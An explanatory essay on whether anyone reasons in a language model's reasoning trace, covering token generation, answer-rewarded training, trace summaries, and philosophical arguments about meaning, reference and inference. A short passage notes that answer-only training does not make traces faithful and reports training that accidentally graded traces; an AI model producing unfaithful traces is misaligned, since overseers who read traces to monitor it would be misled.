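# Is Anyone Reasoning in a Language Model's Reasoning Trace? The View That There Is Only Text

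## What does it mean to say that a reasoning trace has no reasoner?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from a large body of writing. Since 2024, companies have offered language models that write at length before they answer. The model restates the question, tries an approach, writes "wait", goes back and settles on a conclusion. The unedited text between the question and the final answer is called the *reasoning trace*, or trace. *Reasoning models* are models that developers have trained further to write long traces.

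Reasoning traces are full of premises, conclusions and words such as "so" and "therefore". In a person's notebook, text like this would normally show that someone had been working something out. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the same is true of a language model's trace. On the *no-reasoner view*, the trace has the form of inference, but there is no one in the text or behind it who is inferring anything.

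Suppose someone asks a model about a missing parcel, and the trace reads:

> If the parcel was sent on Monday, it arrived by Thursday. It did not arrive by Thursday. So it was not sent on Monday.

The conclusion follows, and people who hold the no-reasoner view can agree that it does. They can also accept that reasoning models perform well. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) points out that an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May, and that nobody denies such models can produce significant and accurate results. The disagreement is about who, if anyone, drew the conclusion about the parcel.

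### How a model produces a trace

Language models take in and produce *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" might get the highest probability. The software then picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back to the model.

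After producing the first two sentences of the parcel trace, the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "So" and 0.1 to "Therefore", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software picks "So", and the model computes new probabilities from the text that now ends in "So". A few steps later, the software picks "not", the word on which the conclusion depends, by the same procedure it uses for every "the" and "it".

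What passes from one step to the next? Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the procedure into a formula:

S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

Here S<sub>0</sub> is the user's input, S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k steps, M is the model's computation of one new token, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Each step also produces many internal numbers, called activations. Software usually stores some of these in a key-value cache so that later steps can use them without repeating the work. If an engineer deleted the cache, the model could recompute its contents from the same tokens.

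Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. The person might do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that an outsider would misread. The words on the board keep the work going, but they may be a poor guide to how it was done. The paper therefore distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the sequence as the model uses it, from "reasoning text", the same sequence as a reader of English understands it. The comparison explains well how information persists, but it doesn't help answer who infers, because it assumes there is a person in the room.

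Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot be reasoning because it only predicts tokens. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and developers later train models for purposes other than prediction. We can know that a model gave "not" a high probability without knowing what kind of computation produced that probability.

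### What the training rewards

A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers typically give it problems with checkable answers and reward it when its final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this process for a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, each with a trace and an answer. An automatic check gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the trace between the designated markers, whether or not the steps in the trace made sense.

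The training procedure then compared each output with the others for the same question:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for output i, and A<sub>i</sub> is its "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs give the right answer and all 16 have the right format. Each correct output gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct outputs more likely and those in the incorrect outputs less likely. The advantage applies to the whole output, so if the parcel trace ended in a correct answer, a muddled sentence would get the same credit as the word "So" three lines later.

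The method raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although the model's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that this kind of training doesn't guarantee a correct trace, even when the answer is correct.

The rule that no one grades the trace has exceptions. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the trace in one language and used a safety model that read the trace along with the answer. Other exceptions were accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, and that the same error affected two other Claude models.

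Training that rewards only answers does little directly to make traces *faithful*, meaning that they correctly report what led to the answer. But an unfaithful trace does not show that no one was reasoning. People can also reason their way to a conclusion and then give a wrong account of how they reached it.

### Raw traces and summaries

Many users who think they have read a trace have read a summary of one. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw text. Users can see only a summary written by a different model, and on recent models even that is hidden unless a developer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe summaries provided in place of the raw text. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, describes an interface that returns the chain of thought itself.

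The no-reasoner view is about raw traces. The difference between a raw trace and a summary matters because the summarizer may have added a word like "So". Quanta Magazine reports that the "chain of thought" OpenAI published for its mathematical result of May 2026 was a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. A conclusion in that document could therefore have come from either expert or from the second model, rather than from the original trace.

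### Inference, consequence and written argument

Part of the trouble is that "reasoning" can refer to several things, and the parcel example contains at least two of them for certain.

*Consequence* is a relation between propositions. One proposition follows from others if it must be true whenever they are. The proposition that the parcel was not sent on Monday follows from the two premises, and it did so before the model wrote anything. It would follow even if nobody had ever noticed.

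A *written argument* is a piece of text that presents some sentences as support for another. The parcel trace is one, with "So" marking the conclusion. A printer can produce a written argument, and so can a child who copies out a logic exercise without understanding it. "It arrived by Thursday, so it was sent on Monday" is also a written argument, but a bad one. Its conclusion does not follow from the rule about Monday parcels, since a parcel sent on Tuesday might also have arrived by Thursday.

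*Inference* is the act or process of drawing a conclusion from premises. (Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for running a trained model.) The customer makes an inference when they look at an empty doormat on Friday, remember the delivery times and realize that the parcel did not go out on Monday, even though they write nothing down. A customer who reasons badly from the same facts also makes an inference.

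A reader can check that the parcel trace is a written argument and that its conclusion follows, but can't tell from the text alone whether an inference took place. That depends on what happened as the model produced the text and on what an inference requires.

### Who inferred that?

One answer is that the reasoner is **the model**. It took in the premises and produced the conclusion, so if anything did the reasoning, the trained network is the obvious candidate. Most people talk this way, and so do the companies in their own documentation.

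Another answer is **the character** whose voice the model produces. The instructions for R1-Zero set out a conversation between a user and an assistant who, in the words of *DeepSeek-R1*, "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", and the model continues the assistant's part. Prompts can also make the character much more specific. Those in *Thinking in Character* (2025) give the model a character's name and profile and ask for a thought process that reflects the character's values or emotional reactions, perhaps in a hesitant tone. With such prompts, one model could write the parcel trace first as an anxious postal clerk and then as a brisk detective. But characters in novels also draw conclusions, and readers do not suppose that an extra inference took place outside the story. Anyone who names the character as the reasoner has to explain how a character in a trace differs from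 one in a novel.

Someone might instead point to **the text itself** and treat the written steps as the reasoning rather than a report of it. This view has some support, since each token in a trace becomes part of the input for the next step, unlike a commentary written afterwards. But a printout of the parcel trace contains the same sentences, and no inference takes place in a printout. The answer is more plausible if "the text" means the process by which the text grows rather than the finished string of words.

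The remaining answer is **no one**. A hypothesis from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and the first author of *Position*, comes close to it. In Quanta Magazine's account, the tokens of a trace fill the model's input with material that makes it more likely to retrieve "reasoning-shaped strings of text", much as a person might mumble words to jog their memory. On this view, there is no chain of thought for the tokens to describe. This is still not a flat denial, because Kambhampati places such "approximate retrieval" somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

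### Three versions and one argument

People who answer "no one" can mean quite different things by it.

The *eliminative version* holds that no inference took place, because no one inferred anything about the parcel. On this view, a computation produced a written argument whose conclusion follows from its premises, but nothing that happened in producing the text counts as drawing that conclusion.

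On the *subjectless-inference version*, the process that led from the two premises to "So it was not sent on Monday" was a real inference, but no one made it, and it is a mistake to look for someone who did.

The *cautionary version* advises against calling traces reasoning or thinking without evidence. It leaves open whether there is a reasoner, so strictly speaking it is related to the no-reasoner view but is not a form of it. Kambhampati and colleagues are its clearest advocates. They say their main argument is about whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution in any logically interpretable way, not whether traces show "human-like reasoning", which they regard as hard to define. They also object to telling users that a trace shows the model's thinking. Someone could accept all of this advice and still believe that the model reasons. Levy and colleagues seem to hold roughly that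 position, since they deny that the text faithfully explains "the model's actual reasoning process", which assumes that there is such a process.

The eliminative version is the boldest of these claims, and it rests on a short argument:

1. Inference needs someone who infers.
2. Nothing in or behind a trace is such a someone.
3. So no inference takes place.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects (3) has to reject (1) or (2). A sceptic might also defend (3) on different grounds, by saying that models merely match new problems to memorized examples and that such a process is not inference, no matter who or what carries it out. Better evidence about the process could answer that objection. It would not answer the eliminative argument, which is based on the claim that no one is there to do the reasoning.

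Defenders of the subjectless-inference version accept (2) and reject (1). Like defenders of the eliminative version, they think the trace has no reasoner, but they deny that inference needs one.

Most critics reject (2) and say that the model is a reasoner, at least of a modest kind. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) proposes that what reasoning models do should count as a subset of human reasoning processes, with its own limits. Cappelen and Dever go further in a 2025 defense that Millière and Buckner discuss. They argue that people reliably recognize when someone has answered a question, and are entitled to apply the same practice to language models. They add that answering makes sense only if the one who answers has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who grants that a model answers should also grant that it has beliefs and intentions.

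Several arguments support (2). One is the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without meaning anything by them. Another relies on a demanding account of inference, such as the philosopher Paul Boghossian's, on which anyone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it. If reasoning requires beliefs, a model without beliefs cannot reason, and Millière and Buckner note that it is controversial whether language models have any.

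Many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too demanding, because the accounts leave out unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. These critics allow that an inference can be a *sub-personal process*, which occurs in a part of a system, as early vision does, rather than being something the whole person or system does. This view helps opponents of the eliminative argument, but it leaves open which premise they should reject. If some process inside the model moved from the parcel premises to the conclusion, an opponent could say that the model inferred by means of that process, and reject (2). Or the opponent could say that the process was an inference even though no person or system as a whole did the inferring, and so reject (1) and accept the subjectless-inference version.

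## Does text learned from text lack the meaning that inference needs?

An inference starts from premises, and a premise has to be about something. The parcel trace seems to have two premises, a rule about parcels sent on Monday and a report that this parcel did not arrive by Thursday. But if the sentences in a trace mean nothing, they only look like premises, and no one could have drawn a conclusion from them.

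There are two well-developed arguments that a language model's sentences mean nothing. One is about what a system can learn from text, and the other is about what a speaker has to intend.

### The octopus on the cable

The argument about learning comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning, on their definition, links form to something else. They write it as a relation:

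M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a listener to do something to a window, which is an object outside language.

Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. Speakers choose words whose conventional meaning suits their intent, and listeners combine that meaning with what they know about the speaker and the situation. If someone says never to invite "two China trips" to the same party, the listener has to work out that a China trip is a person who has recently been to China. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns only from form has too little evidence to discover either kind of meaning.

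Their best-known illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

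Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build one. It notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, which B used to answer with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that B wrote the reply and meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

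The bear episode has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. Current models give usable answers to practical questions worded in new ways. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, but a system that generalizes doesn't need to store them. However, current models also learn from more than text, so their success doesn't cleanly test the argument. Bender and Koller's argument could also accommodate good performance. They wrote that if a system that learned only from separate texts in two languages ever translated as well as one that learned from human translations, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

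What survives is the point about contact. However good its replies become, the octopus has never had anything to do with a coconut.

### What "stochastic parrot" describes

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues gave this picture of language models its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means that chance is involved. They wrote that a language model has no intention to communicate when it produces text, and draws on no picture of the world or of what a reader might be thinking. Their reason was that exchanging thoughts with another person is neither part of the model's training nor something the machine is able to do. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning.

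In the post *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) explains that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. If so, a high test score doesn't refute it. People often cite the phrase as proof that models cannot reason, but a description isn't evidence for the no-reasoner view either. That evidence has to come from something like the octopus argument.

Descriptions can still fit some systems better than others. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that four researchers coined "stochastic parrot" for models that had only learned to predict the next token, when fine-tuning was still new. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, now distinguishes language models from the "AI systems" that companies build with them. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical post on the debate, she does not count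 those systems as stochastic parrots. The post concludes that the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others.

Salvaggio (2026) went through the 2021 passage line by line and is broadly sympathetic to it. The claim about the reader's state of mind gave Salvaggio the most trouble, because companies use human feedback to tune their models' text for an imagined reader. The worry is fair, but a text can suit its readers without its producer having any thoughts about them, as road signs do.

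### What does "bat" mean when a model produces it?

The argument about intentions would apply even to a model that had learned from every photograph of a coconut ever taken. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put it like this:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kinds.
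3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with an ambiguous sentence. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they take Sita to be talking about the equipment, and on that reading the sentence is true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If that's right, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended the animal, even though the listeners had good reason to think she meant the equipment.

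Sita could also borrow a meaning from another speaker. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Sita's "bat" then means whatever the first speaker meant by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, but they think such cases are rare, and the meaning still depends on somebody's intention.

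Pronouns raise the same problem. Take this pair of sentences:

> Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses.

Most readers will picture Maya in the glasses. But if Sita needs glasses to recognize people from a distance, it's natural to picture Sita wearing them. Maya could even be wearing Sita's glasses. A human speaker's intention determines which reading is correct. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, if a model produces the same words without such an intention, there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses, and the model hasn't asserted anything. The same problem would arise for the word "it", which appears three times in the parcel trace.

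Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their argument to unambiguous words too, because they hold that no string of letters means anything by itself. It has a meaning only under a set of conventions, and the speaker's intentions determine which set is in force. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English. On their view, speakers don't have to think about conventions as they talk. An intention can be implicit, and it exists when a speaker's thought explains their words, as when a thought about a flying mammal leads Sita to say "bat".

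Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model couldn't have implicit intentions like this. The software cuts text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning. It represents "bat" with the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the word is about an animal or a piece of equipment. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates which kind of data they represent. And training teaches a model to predict tokens. They conclude that any implicit beliefs a model might have are about which tokens go together, and any intentions it might have are to predict the next token.

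The claim about vectors is true only of the first stage of processing. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) describes how models of this type then build representations that depend on context. After the first stage, "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that different lists of numbers are not yet different concepts, since people could interpret the numbers in countless ways. But a skeptic could say the same about patterns of firing in Sita's brain. To defend (2), Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a theory of what gives any internal state its content, which they won't get from facts about tokens.

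They also have to explain why people learn so much from outputs that mean nothing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be false and irrelevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz meaning*. The reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and forms true beliefs as a result.

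A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has more than that. It has *derived meaning*, which marks have only because of the intentions, conventions or interpretation of beings who already mean things. Carson meant something by her words, and the photocopier preserved them. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's outputs get their meaning in a similar way from the human writing in its training data, because training makes the model sensitive to what is intelligible.

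Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree. They imagine English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the training text were in English* but otherwise unchanged, including its statistics, a model would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model is sensitive to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility.

### From "no meaning" to "no reasoner"

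Neither of these papers sets out to prove that no one reasons in a model's text. Someone who wanted to use them for that purpose would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Whoever infers has to start from thoughts with content, such as the thought that the parcel did not arrive.
2. The sentences in the trace have no meaning.
3. So no one inferred anything in producing the trace.

This argument isn't valid as it stands, because its first premise is about thoughts and its second is about sentences, and either can occur without the other. The customer at the doormat drew a conclusion without writing anything, and a printer can produce meaningful sentences even though it infers nothing.

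The argument still needs the claim that if a model's sentences mean nothing, then nothing inside the model has any content either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend part of this claim when they deny that models have implicit beliefs about what words mean, but they leave room for implicit beliefs about tokens. A system that had such beliefs might draw conclusions from them. It would then be reasoning, though about the word "parcel" rather than about parcels.

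The octopus is in this position. It looks for patterns, forms hypotheses about which words are interchangeable, and decides what to send. Bender and Koller say that it cuts the cable because it is lonely. It reasons throughout the story without knowing what a coconut is. So the story can't show that a system without meaning has no reasoner. A defender of the no-reasoner view needs a further argument that a language model doesn't contain even a reasoner like the octopus.

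At most, the arguments from meaning support the narrower claim that no one inferred *that the parcel was not sent on Monday*, because nothing in the process was about a parcel. That would still be important, because it would mean that a trace is not reasoning about its apparent topic, whatever else the process involved.

### Can a model borrow its words from us?

Even the narrower claim fails if the words in a trace refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen defend this possibility in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) by comparing two cases. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

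The difference is that Luke picked up the name "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back, through a chain of other speakers, to the man himself. Luke doesn't need to know much about Peano. Suppose he has read one short article about him, and the article was wrong, so that Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it.

*Externalism* is the philosophical view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. It explains how people who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms. They rely on other speakers, including experts who know the difference.

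If externalism is right, Bender and Koller's description of the training data omits the relevant fact that people have used these strings of letters to talk about things. People have long used "parcel" to talk about parcels, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's "parcel" to refer to them, even if nothing in the model could detect it.

Mandelkern and Linzen compare the octopus to Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. In time, he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to hold fairly normal conversations. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano. Izzy is about as isolated as the octopus, so isolation can't explain why people judge the two differently. The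 reason may be that Izzy takes part in conversations instead of only listening in, or that he is human and we assume he means what he writes.

This second possibility raises the question of intentions again. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making it too easy to count as a member of a linguistic community. Hilary Putnam, a founder of externalism, expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else. Saul Kripke, another founder, similarly argued that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference, because borrowing requires an intention to use the name as others do.

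Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be minimal, since young children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They leave open whether models can have it and don't claim a decisive argument that models' words refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a general intention to talk as others do wouldn't determine whether "bat" means the animal or the equipment, because others use it for both. In the parcel case, though, the customer could settle what is meant, because they asked about one particular parcel and the trace continues from that question. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", they set aside cases in which a model's output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. Most traces begin with a prompt, so this exception could cover much of what models write.

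Even if the words in the parcel trace refer to the customer's parcel, and the trace therefore contains real premises, it might still have no reasoner. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything, and they address only the question about words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that even a model that could refer would not thereby have intentions to assert or persuade. Externalism can explain how the words in a trace are about something, just as the words in a photocopy of a customer's note are, but it leaves open whether anyone used them to work something out.

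### What text reveals about entailment

Mandelkern and Linzen think it would be strange to accept that a model's words might refer and then worry about its ability to draw inferences. A system that learns from text learns the links between words best, while links between words and the world are hard for it to learn.

William Merrill and several groups of colleagues have tested that idea mathematically. They ask how much one can learn from text about *entailment*, the relation between a single premise and what follows from it.

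In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) begin with an unrealistically simple speaker, who chooses at random among all the sentences they believe. Suppose this speaker has just said "I have two cats." They must also believe "I have a cat," so they are exactly as likely to say that next as to repeat "I have two cats." They are less likely to say "One is orange," because some people with two cats have no orange one. For such speakers, one sentence entails another exactly when the second is as likely to follow the first as the first is to be repeated. An outsider who knew all the probabilities could work out which sentences entail which without knowing what a cat is.

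Real people don't talk at random. The authors therefore turn to *Gricean* speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to give their listeners as much new information as possible for the least effort. They prove that, for these speakers, a sentence x entails a sentence y if and only if:

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

Here p(x, y) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y, and p(x, stop) is the probability of a text that consists of x alone. The left side measures how readily speakers say y after x, and the right side measures how readily they repeat y after saying it. When the two are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, which means x had already conveyed it.

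The proof assumes an ideal model that knows every probability exactly. The paper calculates that estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, and that ten-word sentences would take 10 million times as much text. A language model can generalize beyond the sentences it has seen, but the formula also depends on how often people say the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do this, so the training text has few examples from which a model could learn to estimate it. The paper does report recovering entailments better than chance from a simple model, but the model's artificial language had only seven utterances and three possible states of the world.

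Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real sentences, with models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly. On the broad collections of sentences, models that predicted text better also tended to give better results. But the test worked in reverse, because the models gave higher probabilities to sentences entailed by earlier ones, which people should avoid according to the theory. The direction expected from the theory held for sentences whose entailments depended on "and" and "or", and mostly for sentences about numbers.

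The authors traced the reversal to the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. In six kinds of writing, from Wikipedia to restaurant reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Gricean speakers would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. People repeat themselves for many reasons, and the authors suggest that one of these, explanation, may account for the reversal.

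Written arguments are an especially clear case. The third sentence of the parcel trace adds no information to the first two, so a Gricean speaker would hardly ever write it. But human writers state such conclusions all the time, which gives a model evidence about what follows from what.

These results also limit what Hattiangadi and Schoubye can show with English*. If its speakers were Gricean and produced text with the same probabilities as English, then by the 2022 proof it would have the same entailments as English, even if its words referred to completely different things. Text may therefore provide a lot of information about what sentences entail without determining what their words refer to.

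The 2024 experiment doesn't show that the models were inferring anything. The researchers calculated the entailment scores from the models' probabilities, and a system doesn't always use the information that researchers can extract from it.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), that learning from text has limits too. They studied assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value. Programmers write them to test their code. In Python, the line "assert x == 3" checks that x is 3. Because programmers usually write assertions that hold, a reader could learn from them what the code does. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask any number of questions about whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

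If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, this learner can succeed. To represent "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals "2+2", and uses that string's position as the representation. It gives "4" the same position, so it correctly treats the two as equal.

The method can fail when an expression's value changes with context, as the values of variables and pronouns do. The paper uses programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number m, where m may be infinite. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the answer was "true" every time. Then m could be infinite or it could be 1,001, so whatever the learner predicts for n = 1,001 will be wrong in one of the two cases. The same problem arises after any finite number of questions.

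The proof doesn't cover natural languages, although the paper predicts that those would be harder. Its standard is also severe, since a single mistake counts as failure. A human programmer who didn't know m and could ask only the same questions would face the same limit. The theorem is about how much evidence assertions provide, so it doesn't show a special weakness in machines.

### Training that goes beyond text

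Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Reasoning models don't fit that definition, because their later training rewards correct answers. Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't apply to systems that also learn from reading-comprehension tests, and that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs.

Their example of a programming language shows why the extra training matters. They imagine a model that has learned from all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but has never seen what any of the programs do. They argue that asking it to run a program would be ridiculous, because the training data leaves out the behavior that gives the code its meaning. They considered a reply from colleagues that GitHub also contains tests with sample inputs and outputs, and agreed that a learner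 could get the meaning of Java from those tests, provided that its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

Developers can now go further by running the programs that a model writes and rewarding the model when they work, so the reward depends on what the code does. A similar point holds for mathematics. The automatic check may only compare the model's answer with a stored one, but that answer is correct because of a mathematical fact, and Bender and Koller allow language to be about abstract worlds as well as physical ones. This is like someone on the island telling the octopus which of its catapults had worked. Such training gives a model some contact with what programs and equations are about, but much less with what words like "parcel" refer to.

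A model might make contact with parcels by looking one up in a delivery company's tracking system. Salvaggio thinks little changes in a similar case, where a model checks live data to find out whether a train has left the station, because the train's state still reaches the model as text and the model responds with more text. That is true, but the live text changes when the train is late, which no sentence in the training data does. A person reading a departure board also sees only characters on a screen, but already knows what a train is. Salvaggio's objection therefore depends on the model having no other way to know what a train is.

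Images are the most direct way to supply such a connection. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a system learns from English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now provide the missing connection by training models on images and text together. In the May 2026 post, Bender accepts that such models may meet the 2020 definition of meaning, though only very thinly. The octopus argument therefore no longer simply rules out meaning in these models, but it is unclear how much contact with the world is enough.

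This weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against intentions, though it doesn't answer them directly. A model that has learned from labeled pictures of bats may still not intend to talk about the animal. But they describe training as token prediction from start to finish, and infer that a model could at most intend to predict tokens. If training is a guide to intentions, then a model like R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers, should intend to reach them.

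### Is deduction a special case?

Some arguments seem to need very little meaning. Here is the parcel trace with nonsense words:

> If the blick was dorted on Monday, it fribbed by Thursday. It did not frib by Thursday. So it was not dorted on Monday.

The conclusion still follows. The argument has the form "If P, then Q; not Q; so not P" (*modus tollens*), which is valid whatever P and Q are. The octopus could learn this pattern from the telegraph messages, and not knowing what parcels are would hinder it no more than not knowing what blicks are hinders a reader.

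But the reader does need to understand "if" and "not". On one theory of meaning, *conceptual-role semantics*, a word's meaning depends on how people use it in reasoning. The theory works best for logical words. To mean *and* by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from the two sentences "A" and "B", and to infer either sentence from "A and B". A model that follows these rules would then mean *and* by "and", even without contact with the world.

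Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the same rules describe an AND-gate, an electronic component that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. Nobody thinks the gate means *and*. They argue that the pattern is a template that concerns truth only when meaningful sentences fill the blanks. On their view, a model's sentences are not meaningful, so its "and" isn't either.

This reply depends on Mandelkern and Linzen's earlier conclusion that a model's words may refer. If they are right, the blanks may contain real sentences after all. But the AND-gate example does show that following a valid pattern is not enough to make something an inference about parcels. Likewise, a human reader of the nonsense argument can see from its form alone that the conclusion would follow, without coming to believe anything about blicks. To infer something about the parcel, as the customer at the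 doormat does, one must have thoughts about the parcel.

Robert Brandom, a philosopher of language, would deny that sentences must have meanings before they can be used in inferences. According to his *inferentialism*, sentences get their meanings from their place in a practice in which people give reasons and hold each other to them. Arai and Tsugawa argue that this theory suits language models because it requires neither reference to the world nor psychological intentions. If they are right, a lack of meaning can't be what stops a model from inferring, since meaning comes from inference.

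But for Brandom, an inference is a move that others can judge correct or incorrect, and an AND-gate doesn't make such moves. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that human feedback during training gives models a place in this practice, though they admit that the theory fits the technology imperfectly. A critic could answer that being corrected is different from being responsible for what one has said.

The parcel argument also depends on reference to some extent. It is valid only if "it" stands for the same parcel throughout, though any parcel would do. Pronouns change their value with context, and Merrill and Goldberg's learner could run into trouble with expressions of that kind. In practice, models have plenty of evidence about which pronouns go with which nouns, because that is a relation between words.

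Much of what reasoning models write doesn't have a logically valid form. A trace might continue, "The parcel was still in Madrid at noon, so it won't reach Oslo by one." This is a good inference, but drawing it takes some knowledge of how fast parcels travel. If nonsense words replace "parcel" and "reach", the sentence becomes "The blick was still in Madrid at noon, so it won't frib Oslo by one," and a reader can't judge whether the conclusion follows.

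## What do warnings against humanlike description establish?

Even if the sentences in a trace are meaningful, the words people use for the trace can mislead. The term "reasoning trace" implies that reasoning took place and left a record. Computer scientists have been warning about names like this for fifty years.

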